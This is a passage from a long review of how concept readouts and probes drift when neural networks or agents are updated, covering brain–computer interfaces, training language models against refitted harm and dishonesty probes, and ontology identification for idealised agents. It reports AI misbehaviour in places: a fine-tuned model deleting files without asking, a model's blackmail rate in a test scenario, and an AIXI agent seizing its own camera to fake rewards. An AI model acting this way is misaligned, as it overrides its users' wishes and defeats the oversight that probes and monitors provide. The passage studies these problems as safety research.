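Some people with paralysis can move a computer cursor using electrodes implanted in the motor cortex. A decoder turns the recorded activity into cursor movements. According to *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time*, the recorded signals can change within days or even hours, and recalibrating the decoder interrupts normal use.

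Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, analysed 73 sessions with one participant over five years. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The median R² was 0.39 when the readout was fitted and used in the same session, and 0.21 when it was used one or two weeks after fitting.

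Two kinds of change were responsible, and both have counterparts in language-model probes. First, the average activity shifted, as the scores did in Shire and Kim's tests. In one example, subtracting the new average raised R² from −0.21 to 0.23. Second, the decoder's best direction rotated. The typical angle between two decoders was 41 degrees when they were fitted in the same session and 71 degrees when they were fitted one or two weeks apart. In an example where the neurons' preferred directions had changed greatly, the old decoder's R² was −0.02 even with the new average subtracted, while a refitted decoder's was 0.53.

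Wilson and colleagues inferred which target the participant was aiming at, which let them refit the decoder without interrupting the participant's use of the cursor. A cursor that moves steadily towards one corner is probably heading for something there, even if its path is noisy. They used a *hidden Markov model*, which estimates a sequence of unseen states from noisy observations, to assign a probability to each possible target at each moment. They then retrained the decoder on the inferred targets, giving more weight to the more probable ones. The participant used the cursor over one month without any supervised retraining.

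They compared this with methods that keep the decoder and align the new activity with the old. One of these uses the Procrustes rotation described earlier for translation maps. *From monkeys to humans* notes that if the decoder is kept, users don't have to relearn how to control it at each session. For a single recalibration between two sessions, the methods did about equally well, and all of them failed when the sessions were very far apart. The system therefore has to recalibrate often, each time building on the last. In simulations of two months of use, the Procrustes method accumulated errors over successive recalibrations until it failed, but retraining on inferred targets kept the cursor under control.

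The inferred targets probably helped because they add the information that people move towards the targets they aim at, which the neural activity alone does not provide. The self-labelled probe in the worked example had no such outside check. A team could add one for a harm probe by having reviewers judge a small sample of requests after each update.

Alignment has worked over longer periods in another brain area, the parietal cortex. Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, recorded two people imagining reaching movements over 1,106 and 871 days. After aligning recordings from different days, they found that the main patterns of activity remained stable over several years. Their alignment method, canonical correlation analysis, needs matched samples from both days, which normally means knowing which movement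 each recording belongs to. So this result is closer to refitting from labels than to self-correction.

### Training a model against a refitted probe

So far, the representation has moved for reasons unrelated to the readout. But when developers use a probe's score to train the model, training pushes the representation in directions that change the score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests whether refitting the probe throughout training makes this workable.

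The researchers trained two models to be less harmful: a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse, and Mistral 7B. They trained a third, Qwen3-14B, to be more honest. At each step the model writes answers, and the probe gives every token a score z, which is positive if the token looks harmful or dishonest. The loss is

average of max(0, 1 + z) + β × (change on ordinary requests),

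so a token adds nothing to the first term once its score is −1 or lower. The second term penalises the model for answering ordinary requests differently from the original model. After each step, the researchers refit the probe on the current model's representations and continue. They tried single probes and groups of 16, both linear and nonlinear.

Training against refitted probes substantially reduced harmful answers and kept the model's general abilities close to their original level. Other language models judged the answers, so this result doesn't depend on the probes' scores. The researchers measured honesty with 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it has said it believes. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with 16 nonlinear probes and 0.75 with 16 linear ones. These gains may be somewhat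 too high because the researchers chose which checkpoint to report partly by its MASK score. Training against frozen probes did not produce comparable improvements.

The directions of the refitted harm probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, but harmfulness and dishonesty both stayed readable. Fresh linear probes had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness (0.88 and 0.89 on the original models) and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty (0.99 on the original models). Harm did become harder to read in some later layers. Training each new probe from scratch worked about as well as continuing from the old weights. The researchers present these results as evidence against the view, which they attribute to Zvi Mowshowitz, that developers should never train on signals from a model's internals.

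Fresh probes also did nearly as well on most other datasets as probes had before training. The main exception was MASK, the benchmark that showed the gain in honesty. The dishonesty probe was a weak detector there, with an AUC of 0.73 on the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 after training.

Every refit used the same labelled completions as the first fit. For harm, these were 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a public dataset. Running them through the current model shows whether it still separates those texts, but not whether the probe can separate harmful from harmless answers that the current model writes, which are the ones the probe scores during training. The test on the fine-tuning prompts has the same limitation, because the original model wrote the completions.

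The gap matters because training changed the kinds of answer the models gave. The models trained against harm probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. More often, they switched to a harmless topic, gave unusable instructions or produced disrupted text. The fixed set was not built to cover such answers. A stronger test would have people label a new sample of the model's own answers at intervals during training and evaluate the current probe on them. The labelers would also see cases that the original labels left undecided, such as the surgeon's request for the first harm probe.

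## When a concept stays readable but the model stops acting on it

A probe reads a model's representation from outside, while the model's own later computation uses information from that representation to produce an answer. Training can change how the later computation uses the representation without changing the representation itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a representation can hold information that later computation never accesses, such as leftovers from earlier processing.

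In version 1 of the earlier two-dimensional example, suppose the next layer refuses a request when a weighted sum of the two numbers is above 0. At first the weights are (1, 0), the same as the probe's. Fine-tuning then changes these weights to (0, 1) without changing the representation.

| Request | Representation | Probe's score | Refusal score before | Refusal score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
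| Poison a neighbour | (2, −1) | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Crash life support | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Kill a stuck program | (−2, 1) | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Bake bread | (−2, −1) | −2 | −2 | −1 |

The frozen probe has perfect same-score validity, yet the model now explains how to poison a neighbour and refuses to help with the stuck program. This is tolerable if the probe is only a monitor, since it still flags the poisoning request. But if somebody preserved the concept of harm so that the model would keep avoiding harm, the effort has failed.

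### Information held and information used

A model *uses* a piece of information for a decision if changing only that information changes the decision. In the example, we can change only the danger number of the poisoning request, from 2 to −2. Before fine-tuning, this lowers the refusal score from 2 to −2. After fine-tuning, the score stays at −1, so the decision no longer depends on danger.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, measured this in small artificial worlds where they knew exactly what the model should represent. Each world has a two-part hidden state that generates symbols. A transformer first learned to predict these symbols, which requires tracking both parts. The researchers then trained it to choose actions, with a reward that depended on only one part. To measure whether its decisions still used the other part, they swapped histories that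 differed only in that part and checked whether the decisions changed.

After supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), the model's decisions responded to the unrewarded part only 15% as much as before, but the portion of it that helps predict the next symbol was 98% as readable as before. Li and colleagues call this "rerouting". They found true erasure only after long training with strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

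Reinforcement learning reached the same reward with no loss of use when it included a penalty for moving away from the old model. Such training maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the old model, and the best policy is

π_new(a) ∝ π_old(a) exp(q(a)/β),

where q(a) is the expected reward of answer a. If two answers earn the same reward, the exponentials cancel in their ratio, and the new model prefers one to the other exactly as strongly as the old one did. Suppose the old model, when told to free up disk space, asked before deleting files nine times out of ten, and the reward checks only that space was freed. The penalty preserves the nine to one. But if deleting at once earns just 0.2 more, then with β = 0.04 its odds rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and the model deletes without asking 94% of the time. The penalty protects a concept only where the reward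 is indifferent to it, and Li and colleagues note that most current training recipes leave the penalty out.

Without the penalty, a model can also come to act on a concept more strongly. In two small Qwen3 models, preferences that did not affect the reward became ten to twenty times stronger.

### Answers that run against the representation

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether ordinary language models could judge if a person or an AI wrote a text, a question with a known answer. The study compares six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions, which have gone through the fine-tuning stages that turn a base model into an assistant. The texts are in German and consist of 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

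Laubrock gave each model a text and then asked who wrote it. He recorded how much more probable the answer "AI" was than the answer "human", and converted the AUC of this difference into d′. A negative d′ means the model leans more towards "AI" for human texts than for AI texts. A general bias towards one answer can't cause this, because it shifts the difference equally for all texts. The table gives the probes' median d′ and then the d′ of each model's own answers, before and after post-training.

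| | Chats | Newspaper | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
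| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

The mean change in d′ was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.56 to −0.11. Qwen3's d′ of −1.01 corresponds to an AUC of 0.24, so its answers were related to authorship, but in the wrong direction. The mean change was similar when Laubrock reworded the prompt (−0.29 over three wordings), but d′ fell under every wording in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. In most conditions the models gave the same one-word answer to nearly every text, so d′ describes how they leaned between answers, not how many mistakes they made.

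Probes that read the tokens of the text transferred between the base and post-trained versions with little loss, at most 0.15 in d′ on average at any depth. Many probes on the longer texts had the highest score the test could measure, which would hide small losses. On the chats, where scores were below that maximum, the largest loss was 0.16. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, probes lost much more, between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Newly trained probes could still read authorship there, although in four of the six families they did so less well than before on at least one set of texts. A team that tested only a probe on the text tokens would have seen almost no sign of the change.

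### Where the change happened

A transformer computes a vector for every token at every layer, and each vector can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. Information about the text can therefore reach the answer only through the tokens that follow the text, which contain the question and the cue for the answer. Using two interventions, Laubrock found that most of the change in both OLMo 2 and Apertus had occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

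*Stitching* runs the lower layers of one checkpoint and passes their output to the upper layers of the other. It needs no translation map here because both checkpoints descend from the same weights. On the textbook summaries, the lower layers determined the result in Apertus, whereas the upper layers would have done so if fine-tuning had changed only the final steps. Eight base layers below 24 fine-tuned ones gave a d′ of 0.59, and eight fine-tuned layers below 24 base ones gave −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first six fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the whole loss. These results locate the change only roughly, because some hybrids scored higher or lower than both of the checkpoints they came from (0.43 and −0.04 for the original Apertus checkpoints).

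*Activation patching* runs both checkpoints on the same prompt and, at one layer, replaces one checkpoint's vectors for chosen tokens with the other's. Halfway up the network, replacing the vectors for the text tokens changed almost nothing. Replacing those for the tokens after the text moved the Apertus base model from 0.43 to −0.42 and the fine-tuned one from −0.04 to 0.41. In the lower layers, the text tokens' vectors accounted for part of the change in Apertus, but in OLMo 2 they accounted for none of it at any layer.

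So the internal readout starts in the early layers, rather than acting as a last step on a finished representation. By mid-depth, the change was in the tokens that pose the question and prompt the answer.

### Negated statements, where training repaired the answers

Laubrock also asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. A d′ of 4.54 means a perfect ordering on this task, and fresh probes scored at least 4.31 in every version of every model. The base models often answered poorly. Post-training raised the d′ of their answers from 0.80 to 3.10 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to 4.54 in Apertus, and it also improved both Gemma models' answers. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already answered perfectly, and OLMo 3's answers became slightly worse after post-training.

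In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, a probe trained only on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", ranked false negated statements above true ones. It had learned whether the city and the country belong together, which matches truth in plain statements but not in negated ones. In the fine-tuned models, a probe trained the same way ranked the negated statements correctly.

In this case the representation of the statement itself had sometimes changed. Laubrock moved only the statement's vectors from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into the base model at layer 12, and this reproduced 82% of the repair. In Apertus, moving the statement's vectors never reproduced more than 23%, and most of the repair came from the tokens after the statement.

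### How 2,000 labels set the direction

OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contain 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, but Laubrock found none that ask whether an AI wrote a text. This could explain why post-training improved the model's truth judgements and worsened its authorship judgements. To test this, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 authorship judgements of German news. The table gives the d′ of the answers.

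| Test texts | No judgements added | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other news from the same source | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on three sets of texts but made them worse than chance on the chats. A new probe trained on the same fine-tuned model could still read the chats' authorship, with a d′ of 1.32.

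To find out why, Laubrock trained a probe on news in the *base* model and applied it to the chats. The probe ranked them the wrong way round. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the model that had learned from correct labels, and 0.04 with those of the model that had learned from random ones. The correct labels had apparently connected the answer to a distinction that the base model already drew between AI and human news, and this distinction is reversed for chats. As with the surgeon's request, labels from familiar cases did not determine how the readout would treat a new kind of case.

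This experiment shows that a small amount of data can redirect a judgement, but it doesn't explain the original decline. Training on the ordinary conversations alone left the answers close to the base model's, whereas the official fine-tuning, on about 940,000 conversations, made them worse on newspaper and textbook texts.

The judgement is also narrow. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies separated the texts as well as the probes did, so the neglected information was mostly vocabulary and style. Larger models may make better use of it, and nobody has run the same analysis on harm or consent.

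### Present but not reported

A probe can read some information long before the model can report it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, added a large vector to the representation of one of them and asked which sentence had been altered. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. When the researchers added the vector at a later layer, the same model answered correctly only 37.7% of the time, so poor answers in one set-up don't show that a model is generally unable to report such changes.

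The comparison favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled trials while the model received no examples. A more telling result is that a probe already reached 37.2% on the network before training, when its weights were random. Random weights can carry information forward without the network having learned to use it, so being able to read a concept from a model is very weak evidence that the model uses it.

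Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found a gap between belief and behaviour in a much larger model. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on invented documents that describe an AI with some habit, such as promoting animal welfare, and mention fictional companies and people. In one version, they trained the chat model directly. In the other, they trained the base model and added the resulting weight change to the chat model, which they call *grafting*.

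| | Unmodified | Trained directly | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the invented entities exist | 38.5% | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| Shows the described habit (0–100) | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |
| AUC of the original model's real-or-fictional probe | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Neither the stated beliefs nor the old probe would have predicted the 32-point gap in behaviour. But this is a looser case than Laubrock's, because believing that a company exists is different from having the habit. The gap shrank to about 2 points after further training on example conversations, and in Qwen3-14B it started at only 7 points.

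Nutter and colleagues also tested a 120-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on documents about good values before post-training. Those researchers reported that the documents had cut its rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 19% to 0%. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate was 31.5%, not far below the 37% of a model that had never seen the documents. It is unknown whether the values could no longer be read from the model or were still readable but unused, and the two problems would need different fixes.

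### Testing whether behaviour depends on the concept

After an update, a team that wants a concept to guide behaviour should test the probe and the behaviour separately on the same labelled inputs. It should record the model's probabilities as well as its final answers, because the answers may hardly vary. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example of what final answers can hide. The correct answer Z is 0 or 1, and the model gives the two options scores of 0 and Z − 2. The model always picks the first option because the second score is always lower, yet the second score reveals Z exactly. A wrong answer alongside a correct probe therefore doesn't prove that the information was lost before the output.

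Even if the probe and the behaviour both pass, the behaviour may depend on something that merely accompanies harm in the test set, such as alarming words. Checking this takes an intervention. The team can pick a harmful request with representation x and a similar harmless one with representation y, and replace x by

x′ = x + ((w·y − w·x) / ‖w‖²) w.

This gives x the probe score of y and leaves everything at right angles to *w* unchanged. If the model uses what the probe reads, it should become less likely to refuse. The team then compares this effect with its size before the update and with the effect of equally long steps in random directions.

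If intervening on a direction changes the model's behaviour, later layers can respond to that direction, but they may not rely on it in normal operation. In one of Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests, a small model had to recall which task belonged to which name. Pushing its representation towards the answer that a probe had read raised its accuracy from 32% to 75%, but they caution that the unmodified model may not use that direction. Where the intervention is made also matters. Laubrock found that moving the last token's representation between the two class averages mostly reproduced the difference already visible in the answers, so intervening at an earlier layer or on the text tokens would be a more independent test.

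If moving the representation along the probe's direction changes nothing, the model may be reading the same concept along another direction, or the step may be too small. To check whether the test could detect an effect, Laubrock also moved the representation along the direction in which the model's own answers varied. In 4 of 25 set-ups, even that step had no more effect than random steps of the same length, so a null result in those set-ups is weak evidence about whether the model uses the concept.

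## When the new world model no longer contains the old concept

Repairing a probe for a concept, or intervening on the concept, makes sense only if the updated model still has something that corresponds to that concept. It may not after an ontology change, when the new model describes the same world with different basic objects. If people defined a goal in terms of the old objects, there may be no exact map from the new ones back to the goal's old meaning. Whoever chooses an approximate map also decides what the goal will mean from then on.

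Most of the work on this problem deals with idealised agents rather than trained networks, and consists of definitions, arguments and toy examples.

### An agent that makes diamonds

The standard example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment. An agent with unlimited computing power aims to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Unlike most human values, which are vague, diamond seems to have an exact definition, namely carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

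Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what atoms are made of. In the agent's world model, every atom is a basic object with a type number, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The agent's goal is to maximize the number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. It considers many possible universes made of such atoms, gives more weight to those that predict its observations well, and takes the action with the highest expected count.

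Then its experiments reveal protons, neutrons and quantum effects. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would go on counting carbon atoms. This agent can't do that, because it can only consider universes of indivisible atoms. The simplest such universe that fits the data contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation. It's hard to predict what it would do in our world, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds.

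Allowing the agent to believe in protons doesn't help by itself. If its goal still counts only indivisible type-6 objects, the count is 0 in every universe made of smaller particles, whatever the agent does. All its actions therefore score the same in those universes. Even if it gives them a probability of 99.9999%, its choices depend entirely on the remaining 0.0001%.

### Unknown substrate and unknown representation

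The *ontology identification problem* is how to connect a goal to the right things in a world model that can change. Arbital divides it into two parts.

With an *unknown substrate*, we don't know what diamonds are ultimately made of. We could define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, but that definition also fails if quarks turn out to have parts.

With an *unknown representation*, we know what diamonds are but can't find them in the agent's model. A program that predicts camera images may contain a detailed model of every atom in the room but not indicate which variables represent carbon. It might even simulate a civilisation whose members make the predictions, in which case the concept of diamond would exist only in their simulated minds. Tracking features that split or merge between checkpoints, as described earlier, is an attempt to solve this second part of the problem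 in real networks.

According to Arbital, the second part will probably cause trouble first. A realistic agent would think about an aeroplane in terms of wings when studying flight and atoms when studying chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics.

One possible solution is to describe the structure of diamond and search every new model for something that fits. Arbital's sample description of carbon is an object made of six things of one kind, near six of a second kind and six of a third. The electrons, protons and neutrons in ordinary carbon fit this. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds but has eight neutrons, so a diamond made of it doesn't count under this description. Whoever wrote the description has decided a question that could not come up in a model without neutrons.

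Arbital compares carbon-14 to chimpanzees. Once we redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, the new definition will either include or exclude chimpanzees. The facts about their brains don't settle which definition to choose, because that depends on what we care about.

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that "ontology identification" covers many problems of unequal difficulty. Some changes only add detail, so an old object reduces neatly to a combination of new ones. Most carbon falls into this easy group, though carbon-14 is a borderline case. With other changes, several different things can realise the same old concept, or the old and new descriptions are incommensurable.

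### Carrying a goal over through a probabilistic map

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a procedure for automatically translating a goal from an old finite-state world model to a new one. At each time step in such a model, the agent takes an action x and the world enters one of n hidden states, with probabilities that depend on x and the previous state. The agent then receives an observation whose probability depends on the new state. A model consists of one table of transition probabilities Tˣ for each action and a single table A of observation probabilities. The old model (subscript 0) and the new one (subscript 1) have the same actions and observations because the agent's body hasn't changed.

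The procedure looks for two maps. The first, φ, assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The second, written ψ here, does the reverse. Together they should let each model imitate the other as closely as possible:

ψT₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and φT₁ˣψ ≈ T₀ˣ for every action x, and

A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ψ ≈ A₀.

The first condition reads from right to left. One map translates a new state into old ones, the old model predicts what action x does, and another map translates the prediction back. The result should match the new model's prediction. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals −log p when an outcome is certain and the approximation gives it probability p. The best maps minimize the total divergence.

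The goal then goes through φ. If the agent assigned utility U₀(o) to old state o, its utility for new state s is the average

U₁(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) U₀(o).

In de Blanc's example, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has utility 1, and the other squares have utility 0. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting values, and the best result is below.

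| New square | What the agent sees there | Corresponding old square | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left end | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Neither end | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Neither end | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 |
| 4 | Neither end | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | Right end | 4 | 1 |

The agent still tries to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

The maps are much less accurate in the middle of the corridor. When a move left from new square 3 is translated through the old model, the agent ends up on square 1 with probability 51% and on the correct square 2 with only 35%. De Blanc remarks that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it, but new square 3 returns to itself only 28% of the time. The example succeeds because the goal is at an end of the corridor, which the agent can recognise by sight. If the goal had been to stand on the third of the four old squares, the same map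 would give new square 4 a utility of 1 and new square 3 about 0.5. New square 3 would get this intermediate value because there is no fact about whether the middle square of five is the second or the third of four, not because the agent is uncertain where it is.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It doesn't cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or agents whose sensors or motors have changed. The search also found several different solutions from different starting points.

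Requiring the map to depend only on the structure of the models creates a further limit. Suppose both models include a sealed box whose contents are either good or bad, never change and never affect any observation. Swapping "good" and "bad" leaves all the transition and observation tables unchanged, so a map that swaps them scores exactly as well as one that doesn't. The search could return either map, and the one that makes the swap reverses the agent's preference.

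### Values about things in a person's own model

People care about many things that they will never observe, such as the happiness of strangers. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that human values depend mostly on *latent variables*, the parts of a person's world model that they infer rather than observe. Suppose an AI learns someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds to rank. The person will rank worlds low if the pictures show mass graves, but they won't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI may therefore learn to prefer worlds in which genocides stay hidden, when it should learn to care about the deaths themselves rather than the person's estimate of them.

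What a person values may exist only in that person's model of the world. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts and wants them to actually be happy, not just seem happy. An AI that uses this person's model will make poor predictions, but a better model may lack the variable the person cares about. The *pointers problem* is to find what corresponds to a person's latent variables in the world or in another model, and to say what "corresponds" means.

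If there are no ghosts, one could simply stop worrying about their happiness. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, gives a harder case, in which nearly everything you value, including honesty, hard work and not killing relatives, rests on keeping your ancestors' ghosts happy. On learning that there are no ghosts, you might keep all these values, drop every value that depended on the ghosts, or try to work out which ones the belief had distorted. An AI might be able to predict your choice, but you might not trust your own first reaction, and might want time and help to think it through.

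Demski's other example is depression. Many people think of it as a single hidden condition, while many psychologists see a cluster of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI that models only the symptoms and their links may understand depression better than we do and still have no variable for it. We don't want the AI to go back to the cruder model, or to convince people that they are cured. Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that the best available translation may still be a bad one, and that the system should then recognise the failure. De Blanc's procedure returns the best map it finds without checking whether that map is good enough.

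Demski proposes that the AI should use whatever model people would trust to track what they care about. A patient can trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgment of depression over their own without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. The standard has to be the truth as people conceive of it, because an AI that only had to match people's own estimates could succeed by misleading them. This proposal handles concepts that people cannot redefine for themselves, but only if their trust is justified. We trust psychiatrists partly because of their record in cases we can check, and that record is weaker evidence about cases unlike any before.

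A review posted under Wentworth's article sketches a formal answer. The agent keeps one fixed model for its values, with a reward for each state and laws loose enough to fit many possible worlds. Every hypothesis the agent considers must include a map from its own states to those of the fixed model, and the map must respect how states change. The agent can then learn new physics without losing its goal, because any hypothesis about quarks already specifies which arrangements of them count as carbon. But two hypotheses can make the same predictions while only one counts carbon-14 as carbon. Observations can't distinguish them, so the answer depends on the agent's initial probability for each. The review leaves open what to do about such ties.

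### Valuing observations instead of things

One way to avoid the problem is to define the agent's goal in terms of its observations alone, because their format stays the same whenever its ontology changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, does this. It considers every computable explanation of its inputs and tries to maximise the values that arrive on a reward channel. It can replace classical physics with quantum physics without having to redefine its goal.

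If an agent's goal is defined over its observations, the goal is no longer about the world. An AIXI that valued pictures of diamonds could take over its own camera and show itself pictures. De Blanc rejects this approach because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes the builders want.

Arbital also considers a compromise, in which the agent values whatever *causes* pictures of diamonds. This requires a world model in which causes can be looked up, and it doesn't settle which cause the agent should value. The causes of a picture of a diamond include the diamond, but also a camera and perhaps a printed photograph.

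A comment under the Arbital article defends learning from observations in another way. According to the comment, nobody would build a real system by picking its values from a hand-written list of atoms, so the diamond example may create the problem it is meant to illustrate. A real system would learn what a word refers to from its observations, and could relearn it the same way after adopting a new physics. Current neural networks do learn their concepts from data, which supports this defence. But relearning is a form of refitting, so several new concepts may fit the old examples equally well.

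### Requiring agreement with the old concept

A more cautious rule lets the agent build any world model for making predictions but requires it to keep judging outcomes in the old one. The agent may switch to a new definition of its goal only if it finds one that agrees with the old definition on questions of value.

This prevents an agent from suddenly losing its goal, as the diamond agent does, but definitions that agree on old cases can still differ on new ones. If the agent has only ever dealt with ordinary carbon, "six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons" both pass the test. As with the surgeon's request, more cases of the old kind wouldn't help to choose between them.

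One response is to detect such ties and treat them as a warning. Stuart Armstrong's name for the underlying problem is *model splintering*. Suppose a new model describes situations in more detail than the old one, and let q(e) be the old description of a situation e. A new reward R₁ is a *refactoring* of the old reward R₀ if

R₁(e) = R₀(q(e))

for every situation that the old model covered. The reward splinters when two simple refactorings disagree about situations that the new model allows. The agent should then ask people which one they mean, or act so that the answer matters little.

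A cautious agent can judge each plan by its worst score under any of the refactorings. Suppose plan A produces 100 tonnes of ordinary diamond, and plan B produces 60 tonnes of ordinary diamond and 90 of carbon-14 diamond. Plan A scores 100 either way, while plan B scores 150 if carbon-14 diamond counts and 60 if it doesn't. The agent chooses A because its worst score is higher. If people then say that carbon-14 diamond counts, the agent can switch to B.

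Each new version of a readout has to be compared with the original examples, because a team that checks it only against the previous version could miss an ambiguity. Suppose a robot learns to count red objects in a room where every red object is a cube, and its first model records only colour. "Red" carries over when the robot moves to a bigger room, and again when it later adds shape to its model. Neither step seems ambiguous, but "cube" fits the original examples as well as "red" does.

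The approach also depends on what counts as simple. Without a simplicity requirement, every reward splinters, because "counts red objects, except this one" fits the old cases as well as "counts red objects" does. Simplicity depends on the new model's vocabulary. A rule about temperature may be short in a model that records temperature and long in one that records only departures from normal temperature.

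An agent can't notice a disagreement that depends on a feature missing from its model, so no such detector will catch every case. People can't always answer the agent's questions, either. "Honour" once seemed to be a single thing, but people now separate it into reputation, chastity, personal integrity and a readiness to take revenge. If someone had asked an ancient Greek which of these the word meant, the right answer might have been that nobody had decided. Arbital adds that an agent that asks its programmers for guidance also needs a concept of "programmer" that still works after its model changes.

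### An argument that automatic identification is impossible

Asking people takes time, so it would help to have an algorithm that finds a concept in any new model by itself. One argument tries to show that no such algorithm can be both safe and useful. Take a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show, and a readout that uses the model's internal computation to answer whether a diamond is still in the vault. People supply labels only for an *easy set* of cases, in which they never make mistakes. The argument requires two things of the algorithm:

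- The readout it produces must never answer yes when the truth is no.
- The readout must answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

Suppose an algorithm can always do this. Each new yes is certain to be correct, so we can add that case to the easy set, train a new predictive model and run the algorithm again. If the process stops only when no cases are left, a few easy labels are enough to build a classifier for the concept that is correct in every possible case.

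The argument's proponents find this implausible, because extending a concept to unfamiliar cases depends on what we value. Suppose a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog will starve because its mirrored biology can't use any food on Earth. A diamond turned into its mirror image is as good as before. To determine that mirroring matters for "the dog is healthy" but not for "the diamond is in the vault", a system needs information about what we want from dogs and diamonds. They argue that the easy labels contained no such information, so the algorithm can't exist.

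This argument fails as a proof at several points. Repeating the process might never reach every case. Suppose the cases lie along a line from 0 to 2, the true answer is always yes, and people can judge only the case at 0. The first round might extend the easy set to ½, the next to ¾ and the next to ⅞. Every round meets both requirements, yet no number of rounds gets past 1. The argument also assumes that for every larger easy set, somebody can find a new predictive model whose internal computation helps with the remaining cases, which is close to assuming that the perfect judge exists.

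The argument also changes which cases it covers. It starts with only those that have a definite answer, so the final judge has to answer only those. The mirrored dog is troubling because it is unclear whether the dog counts as "healthy", and unclear cases were supposed to be excluded. A readout could also answer "unclear", and an agent could restrict itself to plans in which the diamond is plainly safe. The proponents reply that recognising an unclear case requires knowledge of our values. For example, rotating a dog is harmless and mirroring it is fatal, though both are simple geometric operations.

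That reply has some force, but the knowledge could come from somewhere other than the labels. The predictive models learn from large amounts of data, which may include much about how people treat dogs and diamonds. The requirement that a yes is never wrong is also much stricter than anything probes achieve, and the argument doesn't rule out a method that is merely reliable. Such a method couldn't be repeated indefinitely, though. If each round had a 1% chance of letting in a false yes, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one would be about 37%.

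An algorithm needs some way to determine where a concept stops applying, and labels from easy cases are unlikely to provide it. This is a narrower point than a formal impossibility, which the proponents say they have not found.

### Concepts that every good model would share

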